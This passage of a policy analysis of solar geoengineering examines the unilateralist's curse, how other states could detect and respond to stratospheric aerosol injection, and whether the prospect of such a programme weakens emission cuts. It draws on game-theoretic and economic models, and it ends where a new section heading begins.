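As an illustration, suppose an SAI programme would make the world worse off by one unit, so that its true value is −1. Each government estimates the value independently, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, and deploys if its estimate is positive. To do so it must overestimate the value by more than 1, which has a probability p of about 0.159. All N governments hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one deploys is

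P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With five governments this is 1 − 0.841^5, or 58%. With the twenty in the original story it is 97%.

Real governments would make correlated errors because they read the same climate studies, and a flaw in a leading model could mislead several of them at once. The table shows the effect of this correlation.

| Governments able to act | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Identical errors |
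|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

Correlation between governments' estimates reduces the risk of a mistaken deployment because it leaves fewer independent chances for one government to be badly wrong. But if the governments all make the same error, nobody is left to disagree, and disagreement is the main warning an over-optimistic government would get.

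The chance of a launch also depends on how harmful the programme is. If five governments make independent errors, the chance that at least one launches is about 95% for a programme worth −0.1, but only 11% for one worth −2. Estimates of rare disasters may be much less accurate, however. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that such disasters leave little data, so actors rely on models and reach very different views. If the errors were twice as large, the chance of a launch for the programme worth −2 would rise to 58%.

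### What well-meaning governments could do about it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor that wants to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough that the bias would disappear if everyone did the same. They describe several ways to follow it.

Governments could pool their evidence. In the example, the average of five independent estimates would be positive only about 1% of the time. If the errors were correlated at 0.5, the average would still be positive about 10% of the time, so pooling helps much less when governments all rely on the same models. People also often still disagree after seeing the same evidence and discussing it at length.

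A government that could not consult the others could adjust its own estimate. Its decision makes a difference only if nobody else deploys, and in that case the others have probably judged SAI harmful. It should therefore ask what SAI is likely to be worth if its own estimate is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each actor should be when proposals are worth zero on average and vary with a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. If four governments followed this rule, the chance that at least one would deploy the programme worth −1 would fall from 50% to 9%. The chance would still be 94% if the programme were worth +1.

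Few governments are likely to reason this way, and the reasoning is unstable when they do. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers people who each receive a verdict, good or bad, on an action. Suppose there are fifteen people and each verdict is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable verdict acted, somebody would take a harmful action 99% of the time. A rational person with a favourable verdict would see that acting matters only if the other fourteen hold back, take this as a sign that the others' verdicts were unfavourable, and hold back too. But if everyone always held back, their restraint would reveal nothing about their verdicts, and anyone with a favourable verdict would again have reason to act.

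The stable solution is for each person who judges the action favourably to act at random about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, the chance that somebody takes a harmful action is then about 43%. This private caution lowers the risk, but communicating and taking a majority vote would lower it far more, to below 2%.

Governments could also follow a group rule while keeping their own opinions, or, in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the curse, though everyone would then be exposed to one person's errors. A majority vote does better. In the example with five governments and independent errors, a majority would wrongly favour deployment about 3% of the time. Where no vote is possible, a government could act only if it thought a majority would agree.

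A large group of biologists in the United States did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. National rules alone would not work as well for SAI, because the country with the most favourable view of deployment would be the most likely to permit it.

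A vote on SAI would also require deciding who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues start with the actors able to carry out the action, but recognise that this could skew the result. A state that had always thought SAI a bad idea would not have built the aircraft, and so would have no vote. They also consider including everyone the action would affect, and excluding any state that intends to deploy whatever the outcome. They leave the question open. Since this question is close to the whole political dispute over SAI, a majority rule would be hard to set up.

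### Objections to conformity

The principle could make people too timid. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might have made history worse, because much progress came from people whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. The earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) even calls it "embarrassing" that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

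Hornbein (2020) takes the objection further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. He argues that people who want to act alone already face ridicule, punishment and lack of money, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. He prefers arguments about the specific harm an action might do. His examples of valuable unilateralists include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who pressed doctors to wash their hands.

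Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting excessive deference. Hornbein's examples are also a poor guide to SAI. Schindler did not share a goal with the people he defied, so the model does not describe his case. Semmelweis could try handwashing in one hospital ward and stop if it failed, but nobody can try SAI at full scale in just one country. The objection is much less persuasive for SAI than for science and whistle-blowing.

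Deference could also silence a minority that is right. In a comment on Hornbein's post, one reader imagines that 90% of a population take their opinion from the same guru. Their agreement is then little more evidence than one opinion, while independent dissenters who agree with each other may have better evidence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein told the Los Angeles Review of Books that encouraging competing views in the Obama White House, where he worked, had helped to avoid many mistakes. People can act with the majority and still dissent openly, but those who expect to lose every vote may stop gathering evidence for their side.

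"The Unilateralist's Curse" (2013) also raises the concern that following the principle could make powerful groups more powerful. A criminal cartel becomes more dangerous if its bosses learn to settle their differences, and society may be better off if any of them might leave. Similarly, a small group of states able to deploy SAI could follow the principle among themselves and still impose their decision on everyone else.

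### When one party can block

The curse works in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement, because the most pessimistic government can then block it for everyone. If an SAI programme were worth +1 and five governments each held a veto, the chance that at least one would wrongly block it would be 58%. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution, though some vetoes reflect national interests rather than a mistaken view of the common good. Armstrong concludes that actors who can block a project should revise their estimate of its benefits upwards.

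Requiring every state to consent to stratospheric aerosol injection would protect the world well against a mistaken deployment but could easily prevent a beneficial one. The collective veto that Biermann and colleagues want for the poorest countries would be less vulnerable to one government's error, provided those countries had to agree among themselves before using it. Critics of the campaign against SCoPEx, the Harvard balloon experiment planned in Sweden, could see the experiment's cancellation as mistaken blocking, but whether it was depends on how much researchers would have learned from the flight.

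A mistaken veto is easier to correct than a mistaken deployment. A government can withdraw a veto later, and although the planet warms in the meantime, a ten-year delay made little difference to the climate in simulations by Brody and colleagues. Stopping a large SAI programme suddenly would cause termination shock. It is therefore reasonable to accept more mistaken vetoes than mistaken deployments, at least while the delay remains short.

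### How far the curse applies to SAI

Armstrong accepts the theory but doubts that it often describes real politics. He thinks a single city is very unlikely to start a global project over the world's objections, because international negotiations make governments share information and compare estimates. Institutions built for other purposes therefore greatly reduce the curse. He thinks it remains dangerous where disasters are rare but extreme, regulation is weak or the technology is new. SAI meets at least two of these conditions because it is new and no world body has clear authority over it.

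The chance of a mistaken deployment also depends on the number of actors. If only the United States and China could continue a large programme against strong opposition, as Horton and colleagues argue, the chance in the example would be 29%, compared with 82% for all ten states they consider technically capable. Penalties would also reduce the risk. If each of the ten expected a penalty that it counted as one unit of lost value, it would deploy only when its estimate exceeded 1, and the chance would fall from 82% to 21%. Threats from other states can therefore have the same effect as leaders doubting their own estimates, which leaders tend to find harder than responding to threats.

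*The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on the economics of deployment, suggests that a vulnerable country's credible threat to act alone may induce others to deploy together first. Joint deployment might be better designed, but it would overcome the unilateralist's curse only if the partners could also persuade the most optimistic state to stop.

### Halstead's case for delaying research

In *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, John Halstead (2018) found a tentative case for research on governance and security, and judged that the risk of unilateral deployment was overstated. He later changed his mind about research, and in *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research* he proposes waiting until around the middle of the century.

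Halstead argues that once SAI was running, people would blame it for droughts and floods whether or not it had caused them, so all the major powers would have to agree to it and keep agreeing for decades. He expects them to agree only when warming is very bad for every region, at perhaps 3 to 4 °C. He doubts that Russia would agree sooner, because he thinks it could gain farmland and access to the Arctic from moderate warming. Even with very high emissions, 4 °C is at least fifty years away, so he doesn't expect SAI to be used before about 2070.

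Research might weaken mitigation or uncover more dangerous ways to alter the climate. One suggested example is a long-lasting nanoparticle that could in theory cause an ice age, though Halstead doubts it would be feasible as a weapon. He thinks twenty years would be enough to prepare, which roughly fits Reflective's roadmap, so he sees little to lose by waiting.

The timetable depends on nobody acting early. Small actors could not deploy at scale, which supports Halstead, but his case is weaker for a large state in desperate circumstances. The Regulatory Review's *It Only Takes One* describes work by Craig Martin and Scott Moore, who discuss a scenario from Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*. In the novel, a heatwave kills twenty million people in India, and the Indian government starts SAI by itself. Martin and Moore argue that nobody can dismiss this as fiction.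 Other powers could probably stop India, but after so many deaths they might not want to.

The climate scientist Ken Caldeira thinks the world needs to understand what would happen if somebody felt compelled to cool the Earth rapidly. In C2G's *An interview with Ken Caldeira*, he accepts limits on gaining knowledge only where doing so would lead to imminent harm, and he says solar geoengineering experiments would not. Halstead worries about slower harm, so the two disagree partly about which risks should count.

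A delay in research would also be vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because any funder that valued research more highly than the others did could break it. Britain's public programme and Stardust's investors have already funded research. If careful governments stopped their own research now, the main effect would be to reduce their ability to evaluate research done by others.

Research could make a mistaken deployment more likely by showing more states how to deploy, or less likely by improving their estimates. In the example with five governments and independent errors, halving the size of the errors would cut the chance of a mistaken deployment from 58% to 11%. If the same research also doubled the number of governments able to deploy, the chance would still fall to 21%. Research that improved only the estimates of cooling would help less.

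## How other states could detect a release and respond to it

Fear of other states' reactions could deter a government from deploying stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), but only if those states would notice a programme and could do something about it. They would almost certainly notice a large programme. They would find it harder to trace a small release or to prove what a programme had done to the weather, and any forceful response could also hurt the state that chose it.

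### What satellites and observers can see

A secret programme big enough to change the climate is very unlikely. Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026), in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, describe two ways outsiders could discover one long before it affected them. Satellites that already monitor sulphur pollution from individual sources on the ground could detect the fresh plumes, and observers could see the aircraft. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs*, estimated that a programme would need about 4,000 flights by airliner-sized aircraft in its first year, rising by about 4,000 a year, which is about 11 flights a day at the start and 160 a day by the fifteenth year.

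Satellites can also look for the droplets that form from the sulphur. One technique, solar occultation, measures how much sunlight the atmosphere blocks as the Sun rises or sets behind it. An instrument on the International Space Station does this about 30 times a day. Lange, Niemeier and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments*, simulated steady releases of 1 and 2 million tonnes of sulphur a year. An instrument of this type could not detect either release in the first month, but could detect both once the layer had built up, which took about two years. The smaller release equals 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, enough to cool the planet by perhaps 0.1 to 0.25 °C.

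A slow release is hard to distinguish at first because volcanoes and wildfire smoke keep changing the background. A programme releasing two million tonnes a year would add about 5,500 tonnes a day, whereas the recent eruption of the Hunga volcano in Tonga injected around 1 million tonnes. Over time, a steady supply of sulphur with no eruption to explain it would look suspicious. Lange, Niemeier and colleagues (2026) found that a very large programme might let so little sunlight through the aerosol layer at some latitudes that an occultation instrument could no longer measure the layer properly.

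Small tests could stay hidden. Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026), in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding*, conclude that existing satellites cannot observe releases of a few tonnes to some tens of tonnes. In their simulations, a proposed European satellite called CAIRT could observe them within hours or days, but the European Space Agency did not select it. New satellites typically take more than five years from the first large-scale funding, according to Reflective's *Satellite Observational Infrastructure*. A hidden test of this size would not harm anyone's climate, but other governments would miss an early sign that somebody was preparing for larger releases.

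### The American warning system

The United States has been trying to close this gap since 2020, when Congress began funding a monitoring programme at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). *The U.S. is building an early warning system to detect geoengineering* (Flavelle, 2024) reports that, as part of the programme, scientists in Boulder, Colorado, release a balloon every few weeks. The balloon climbs to about 27 kilometres, carrying a $15,000 instrument the size of a lunchbox that draws in air and scans it with a laser. The scattered light shows the number and size of the particles.

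NOAA and its partners launch similar balloons less often from Alaska, Hawaii, New Zealand, Réunion and Antarctica. These launches are meant first to establish what is normal at each site. NOAA wanted regular launches from seven sites for three to five years before relying on the system to identify an unusual increase.

If a balloon detected a plume, NOAA would attach a sulphur dioxide detector to a NASA WB-57, one of the few aircraft able to reach the stratosphere. The detector can measure one part per trillion. Troy Thornberry, who ran the programme, thought the aircraft could be in the air within three weeks and that the flights would cost $1–1.5 million. Sandia National Laboratories, which also develops methods for detecting nuclear tests, would then work backwards from the plume to estimate when and where somebody had released the material, and how much. Sandia's scientists built and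 tested their algorithm with data from the Pinatubo eruption, which was a single enormous burst. A series of small flights from several bases would be much harder to trace.

In December 2024 the system was still years from being ready and had a budget of less than $1 million a year. Its future has since become less certain. The president's proposed budget for fiscal 2026 would have eliminated all of NOAA's research laboratories, according to *NOAA Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research FY 2026 Presidential Budget* (2025), from Senator Cantwell's office. Congress continued to fund the research, but the White House sought similar cuts for fiscal 2027. Balanced Weather's *White House releases FY27 budget* reported 718 NOAA grant actions so far that year, compared with 2,696 in fiscal 2025, and suggested that officials were deliberately withholding the money.

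Private donors now fill part of the gap. Reflective, an organisation that promotes SAI research, is helping to keep together the team that would detect SAI. Its *Ensuring Continuity for Atmospheric Research* lists five researchers Reflective has begun to support, including Alexandre Baron, who worked on the balloon instrument.

Thornberry knew of no other country with a similar system. NOAA publishes its data, so other governments can use it, but a government that suspected the United States of a release would be relying largely on American measurements.

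### Naming the culprit and proving harm

Finding unusual particles does not reveal who released them, because sulphate from different sources looks much the same once winds have mixed it. Better evidence would probably come from intelligence agencies, which could watch airbases, aircraft factories and large purchases of sulphur.

Proving an effect on the climate takes longer still. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, trained a statistical program on simulated climates to identify which of five injection strategies was in use, all aiming for the same global temperature. Using temperature, rainfall and sea ice from around the world, the program could tell the strategies apart 8 to 14 years after deployment began, with a peak accuracy of 87%, compared with 20% for guessing.

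Other states would detect a lopsided programme sooner. Petchetti and Visioni cite earlier work in which a computer program identified, within about two years, which of seven latitudes an uncoordinated actor had used. These results come from model climates in which nothing unexpected happened, so real delays could be longer. Even a correct identification would not show that SAI had caused a particular drought. According to *Detecting sulphate aerosol geoengineering with different methods*, SAI may be harder to detect in rainfall than in temperature, especially within one region.

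False accusations may therefore be a more common problem than hidden programmes. After flash floods in Ladakh in July 2023, some people in India asked whether Chinese cloud seeding upstream was to blame. *The National Security Case for U.S. Leadership in SRM Technology* (Banks, 2026) cites the episode as a warning and notes that nobody has found evidence of a link. Lavery (2025), in *Defence Strategic Communications*, describes how adversaries can use disinformation to prevent sensible debate about cooling technologies. Good monitoring would also help an innocent government defend itself against a false accusation.

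### Particles that carry a label

To help attribute a release, *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) proposes that manufacturers label their particles with harmless trace elements or isotopes, using a different combination for each batch. Twenty markers at ten possible levels each would give 10²⁰ combinations. Even if factories assigned codes at random to 100 million batches, the chance that any two would match would be about 1 in 20,000. A second, secret signature from the factory would expose anybody who copied the public code.

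They also propose that states agree on how much sunlight the particles may reflect, and check compliance by measuring the particle layer. Disputes would then be about whether an operator had exceeded its limit, which is easier to establish by measurement than who caused a drought. However, such rules would favor operators over the people downwind, because a country that suffered a drought while the operator stayed within the limit would have no claim, even if SAI had caused the drought.

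Three of the four authors work for Stardust, a company developing engineered particles, and the fourth, the Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman, advises it. Stardust's specification, *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026), requires a label that records the batch, injection site and date. The scheme works only with manufactured particles, so a treaty that required it would rule out sulphur and create a market for products like Stardust's. The paper estimates that a full programme would cost about $100 billion a year, well above most estimates for sulphur. It calls deployment premature. The same four people repeated their case for early work on measurement in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* on 3 December 2026.

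Their commercial interest does not make the chemistry wrong, but labels would help least against a government acting alone, which is what other states fear most. That government would probably use cheap, unlabelled sulphur. Inspectors would then know that the particles did not come from an authorised programme, which would rule out some suspects but not identify who released them. Labelling is more useful for partners who want to check on each other.

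### Diplomacy, sanctions and force

A government that has found a programme would probably start by presenting its evidence and demanding talks. Better detection makes this easier but does not guarantee that the programme will stop. The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban treaty has more than 300 stations and detected all six North Korean tests, but North Korea kept testing despite being detected. The treaty itself has never entered into force because several key states have not ratified it.

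Sanctions would be most effective during the years when a state was still building up its fleet. Sulphur is too common to embargo, but a growing programme needs new aircraft, engines and spare parts every year, and few countries make them. Once the fleet was complete, an embargo on these goods would take much longer to have an effect.

A military attack on a deployment programme is physically possible. Banks points out that SAI would need hundreds of specialised aircraft and four to six airbases, so another air power could intercept the aircraft and destroy the bases. Both would be large, visible targets. But six of the ten states that Horton and colleagues consider technically able to deploy have nuclear weapons, and some of the bases would probably be in other countries. Few governments would risk a war over cooling they merely disliked. A threat to bomb a weaker state's programme in its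 first year is much more believable.

### Cancelling the cooling

Counter-geoengineering would let a state respond without attacking anyone. The state could release short-lived substances that trap heat, or a chemical that makes the sulphate less effective. Neither method exists as a working technology. The first would also leave the climate changed, because SAI affects rainfall more than a greenhouse gas does for the same change in temperature. Cancelling the cooling with a greenhouse gas might therefore restore the temperature but leave the world drier.

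*Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, a 2019 paper by Daniel Heyen, Joshua Horton and Juan Moreno-Cruz, studies this power using a game that the three explain in an article for LSE. In the game, two countries prefer different temperatures. They first decide whether to sign a treaty, either a moratorium or an agreement to deploy at the level that is best for the pair. A country signs only if it would be better off with the treaty. Without one, each country does whatever suits it best. The paper compares a world in which countries can only cool the planet with one in which they can also warm it.

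A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the power to warm can lead to either agreement or conflict. Suppose a hot country wants 4 units of cooling and a cold country wants none. The hot country produces h units of cooling and the cold one w units of warming, so the net cooling is y = h − w. Each country's loss is the square of the gap between y and what it wants, plus k times the square of its own effort. Each adds effort until another unit would cost as much as it gains, which happens when

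4 − y = kh and y = kw.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 4 − 2y = ky, so y = 4/(2 + k). The table shows the losses when intervening is a small burden (k = 0.1) and when it is a large one (k = 2). When the countries deploy jointly, they share the work equally.

| Outcome | Cheap: hot country's loss | Cheap: cold country's loss | Expensive: hot country's loss | Expensive: cold country's loss |
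|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cooling is possible, no treaty | 1.5 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 1.8 |
| Warming is possible too, no treaty | 48.3 | 39.9 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Moratorium | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Joint deployment | 4.3 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

When intervening is cheap and only cooling is possible, the hot country acts as a free driver and produces 3.6 units of cooling. If the cold country can respond with warming, the hot country produces 21 units of cooling and the cold country 19 of warming, for a net cooling of 1.9. Both would do far better under a treaty for joint deployment or a moratorium, so they have a strong reason to sign one, although the hot country would prefer joint deployment and the cold country a moratorium.

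When intervening is expensive, neither country wants to do much of it, so competing does limited harm. The hot country loses less by competing than it would under a moratorium, and the cold country loses less by competing than it would under joint deployment. They therefore can't agree on either treaty, even though joint deployment would cut their combined loss from 15 to 10.7. In this example, the countries reach an agreement only when competing would be ruinous.

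Heyen and colleagues likewise find that the prospect of a "climate clash" can make a free driver compromise, but that cooperation may still fail. They add that a moratorium could be worse than letting the free driver act if it prevented cooling that would have reduced the damage from warming. In their example with cheap intervention, the combined loss is 16 under a moratorium and 14.7 with the free driver. If countries want similar temperatures, they largely stop competing over how much to cool and instead have to settle who will pay. Heyen and colleagues acknowledge that real negotiations would involve many countries and that rainfall would matter as well as temperature.

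### What people do in laboratory games

Experiments with human players give less reason to expect a sensible compromise. *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) compared two-player games with games among several players, with and without the option to cancel other players' cooling. As the free-driver model predicts, players produced more cooling than was best for the group. When they could also cancel cooling, the group lost heavily and some players ended up much worse off than others. Abatayo and colleagues attribute this partly to strategy and partly to behaviour that strategy does not explain. Losses were larger still in the games with several players, which are more like world politics.

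In the example with expensive intervention, both countries would be better off than in the contest if the hot country paid the cold one 2 units to accept joint deployment. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, ran a laboratory game in which players could make such payments. In theory the payments should have brought cooling down to the best level for the group, but they helped only a little, especially when there were several players. Governments have more time and better advice than participants in an experiment, but they have to justify payments to voters and trust the other side to keep its promise.

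A threat can restrain others only if they believe that its maker would carry it out. In the cheap version of the example, the cold country's threat to warm the planet is credible. If the hot country had produced 3.6 units of cooling, the cold country could cut its loss from 13.2 to 1.2 by cancelling most of that cooling, so it would want to respond even if it had never made a threat.

States could also use SAI as a threat. *On the credibility of threats to avoid the deployment of solar geoengineering* (Finus and Furini, 2024) models a mitigation agreement whose members threaten to deploy SAI if a country refuses to do its share. It shows that such a threat can keep every country in the agreement, so that nobody has to deploy. But the threat becomes less credible the more damage SAI would do, because deployment would also hurt the countries making the threat.

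### Why a running programme is hard to stop by force

Termination shock makes an attack on an established programme dangerous for the attacker as well. Yahav and colleagues estimate that the particles' cooling effect would disappear within one to three years if the flights stopped. Temperatures would then rise everywhere, including in the attacking country. Destroying the particles with a chemical would cause the same warming sooner.

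In the first years, when SAI might be masking a few hundredths of a degree of warming, an attacker could destroy the fleet with almost no effect on the climate. Twenty years later, the same attack might cause a global disaster. Opponents therefore have a reason to act early, perhaps before they know whether the programme is harmful, while the operator has a reason to expand quickly until no one would dare to stop it. Both incentives work against the cautious start that supporters of gradual deployment recommend.

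An operator could also threaten to stop the flights unless others met its demands. The threat would be hard to believe, since the operator would suffer too, but a government in a severe crisis might stop them anyway.

Spare capacity would reduce these dangers. A short interruption does little harm, so if several states kept aircraft and material in reserve, they could resume the flights after an attack or a collapse. Yahav and colleagues estimate that measurements of the aerosol layer could give them about a year's warning before surface temperatures responded. But every state with a reserve fleet could also start or enlarge a programme on its own judgement.

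### The argument for leading before China does

In 2026 some Americans began to argue that the safest response to another state's programme was to be ahead of it. One of them is Banks, who worked in the White House under George W. Bush and Trump and now heads the American Council for Capital Formation. He wants the United States to lead in SAI before China does. He argues that the first country to control the patents and the aircraft could charge others for access, much as China's position in batteries gives it influence over electric vehicles. He also fears that China could turn climate science into a weapon through its policy of combining civilian and military research.

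The comparison with batteries is weak for sulphur, which nobody can patent and many countries can buy, but stronger for aircraft and engineered particles. Banks accepts that SAI would be a blunt and unreliable weapon that could harm whoever used it, but he expects artificial intelligence to make its effects more predictable. The introduction to Lazard's collection for the Carnegie Endowment explains that this would give an attacker only limited help, because part of the uncertainty about regional effects comes from chaotic variation in the climate, which better models cannot remove.

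Banks offers little evidence that China intends to deploy. He cites the policy on military research, a growing body of Chinese modelling, and a 2024 study which found that SAI could reduce extreme rain in eastern China but worsen droughts in the north and north-west. The risk of worse droughts gives Beijing a reason for caution. The Carnegie collection, an attempt to infer the positions of several states and industries from public information, found that their interests and strategies were still unformed but changing quickly. An earlier Carnegie paper, *Geoengineering: Assessing Risks in the Era of Planetary Security* (2025), lists worse international tensions among the main risks of geoengineering, alongside direct harm and failure. An American effort to stay ahead of China could create such tensions by convincing each country that the other's research was preparation for use.

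Several of Banks's recommendations would make that less likely. He wants advance notice of experiments, open research data and better American monitoring, though the last is hard to reconcile with the proposed cuts at NOAA. His main diplomatic proposal is a compact among the G7 countries and their partners to set common standards. It could restrain its members, but it would have little influence over China because it would be formed to keep China from writing the rules. China is one of the two states best able to continue a large programme against opposition. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on nuclear weapons because each could use its own satellites to check the other's compliance. A similar agreement on SAI would have to include China and rely on measurements that both sides trusted.

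## Whether the prospect of solar geoengineering weakens emission cuts

Solar geoengineering could worsen climate change before anyone deployed it, if people cut emissions less because they expected a cheap remedy. This worry kept many scientists away from the subject before 2006, and supporters of a non-use agreement still raise it. The worry combines three claims: that individuals would care less about emissions, that governments would cut them less, and that fossil fuel interests would use the idea to delay climate policy. Most experiments test the claim about individuals, who have the least influence over emissions.

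### Why "moral hazard" is an imperfect name

The worry is usually called moral hazard, a term from insurance. An owner who has insured a building against fire has less reason to install sprinklers, because the insurer would pay for most of the damage. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes how the legal scholar Albert Lin tried to apply the term to geoengineering. In Lin's comparison, research is the insurance policy, the government is the insurer and the public is the insured.

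The comparison with insurance is loose because no outside insurer would pay if SAI failed, so the public would bear the loss. The term "moral hazard" fits better between generations, since people who emit more today because they expect SAI would leave the danger of termination shock to their descendants. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* calls the term a misnomer and prefers "crowding out", meaning that one remedy displaces another. Some psychologists and economists speak of "risk compensation", as when drivers in safer cars take more risks.

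Cutting emissions somewhat less because of SAI could be justified. Suppose another tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm, so that any cut costing less than $100 a tonne is worth making. If SAI reliably reduced the harm to $60, cuts costing between $60 and $100 would no longer be worth making, and the money could do more good elsewhere. But if governments expected SAI to reduce the harm to $20 and it reduced it only to $60, they would also skip worthwhile cuts costing between $20 and $60. If nobody deployed SAI, every cut they had skipped would have been worth making.

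Even a correct estimate of average harm could hide serious losses for some people. A fishing community would still suffer from ocean acidification, and a region that became drier might be harmed by both the extra emissions and the SAI.

### A government that cannot bind its successors

*Mirage on the horizon* (Acemoglu and Rafey, 2023) shows how geoengineering could do harm even if it worked as hoped. In the paper's model, companies first decide whether to pay for cleaner technology, based on the carbon tax they expect. The government then sets the tax equal to the harm done by one more tonne of carbon. It would like to promise a higher tax, because when a company adopts clean technology, the companies that later replace it can do so more cheaply. But once companies have invested, the government has no reason to keep that promise. Companies foresee this and invest too little.

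Governments have reversed policies meant to cut emissions. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014, and Spain went back on its solar subsidies after production costs fell unexpectedly.

SAI would make the problem worse by reducing the harm from each tonne, and therefore the tax companies expect. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Let S be the amount of carbon in the air above a harmless level, and S²/2 the total harm, so that one more unit of carbon does S units of harm. Companies adopt clean technology only if they expect a tax of at least 100.

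| | Total harm | Tax at carbon level S | Carbon level at which the tax reaches 100 | Total harm at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without SAI | S²/2 | S | 100 | 5,000 |
| SAI halves the harm | S²/4 | S/2 | 200 | 10,000 |

If stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) halves the harm when S is 100, the expected tax falls to 50 and companies stop switching to clean technology. Carbon accumulates until S reaches 200, when the tax is back at 100 and switching becomes profitable again. By then the total harm is twice what it would have been without SAI.

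The outcome depends on how quickly harm grows with carbon. If harm grew extremely steeply, a small increase in carbon would restore the tax, and SAI could still reduce the total harm. Using standard estimates of climate damage, Acemoglu and Rafey find that technologies like SAI would significantly reduce clean investment, increase emissions and leave people worse off, while carbon removal would probably leave people better off. Acemoglu and Rafey describe the calculation as primarily illustrative, but their general conclusions hold when the government can also subsidise clean technology directly. A credible commitment to future carbon taxes could prevent these losses.

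In the model, a benevolent government taxes carbon at its true cost. Many real governments charge little or nothing for carbon, so they have little or no tax to cut. If SAI weakened mitigation in those countries, it would have to do so in some other way, such as by reducing support for clean energy subsidies or for limits on coal.

### What SAI could do to the price of carbon

In *The Geoengineering Put*, which first appeared in May 2026, the economists Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue estimate how much SAI might lower the carbon tax. They compare SAI to a put option, a contract that limits an investor's losses if the price of an asset falls. In their main scenario, SAI starts when warming reaches 2 °C and holds the temperature there. While the programme lasts, further emissions do no extra harm through warming, though they still acidify the oceans.

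If the programme were certain to continue, SAI would lower the best carbon price from $121 a tonne to $33 when carbon dioxide is at 600 parts per million (the model starts at 427).

Termination risk is a reason to raise the carbon price again. Hartzmark and Shue assume that a running programme has a 1 in 200 chance each year of ending for good, and that the resulting economic damage grows with the warming the programme had masked. Above about 665 parts per million, another tonne of carbon does more harm with SAI than without it, so a well-informed government would tax carbon more heavily. A government that ignored termination risk would keep the tax low even as emissions became more harmful.

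Even decades before deployment, the expectation of SAI lowers the best carbon price by about 3.4%, from roughly $70 to $68 a tonne, and raises the value of fossil fuel companies by 6.5%. If governments instead planned to hold warming at 1.5 °C, the price would be about 29% lower and the companies would be worth about 30% more. These companies therefore have a financial reason to encourage the expectation of SAI. In the main scenario, termination risk makes SAI reduce their value only above about 667 parts per million, a level most of a century away at recent rates.

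The model's results also give reason to doubt that SAI would allow time to develop carbon removal. A lower carbon price reduces the reward for inventing a cheap method, although the prospect of SAI delays the expected breakthrough by only about a year, from 49 years to 50. A bigger problem comes after the breakthrough, because the lower carbon price would encourage new emissions even if people could remove 15 billion tonnes a year at no cost. Without cheap clean energy, these emissions would cancel out the removal at around 644 parts per million, well above the 512 at which SAI could safely end.

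Hartzmark and Shue still find that SAI makes people slightly better off in their main scenario, by 0.015% of consumption. Acemoglu and Rafey reach the opposite conclusion, and much of the difference seems to come from how strongly clean technology depends on the carbon price in each model. The tiny gain that Hartzmark and Shue find is not good evidence that SAI would be worthwhile. They make pessimistic assumptions about termination, but they leave out side effects while the programme is running and assume that the whole world agrees on the right carbon tax.

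### When the threat of SAI might increase mitigation

A country that fears someone else's SAI might cut emissions to make deployment less likely. Suppose a northern country could avoid 4 units of climate damage by making cuts that cost it 6. It would not make them for that benefit alone. Now suppose a hotter country will deploy SAI unless the northern country makes the cuts, and that SAI would leave the northern country 5 units worse off overall. The cuts would then avoid a total loss of 9 units, so the northern country would do better to make them.

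The same threat would weaken mitigation if the northern country expected to benefit from SAI. If SAI would spare it 3 of the 4 units of damage, it would lose only 1 by refusing to cut emissions. The effect also occurs only if the northern country emits enough for its cuts to change the hotter country's decision, and few countries do.

Several papers that cite Weitzman's free-driver model explore how the prospect of solar geoengineering affects emission cuts. Adrien Fabre and Gernot Wagner (2020) found that the availability of risky geoengineering can make an ambitious mitigation agreement more likely. Finus and Furini likewise found that a threat to deploy stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) could hold a mitigation agreement together, provided the threat was credible. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle whether SAI would increase or reduce mitigation, which depends on whether governments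 see it mainly as protection or as a danger.

### What people do when they learn about SAI
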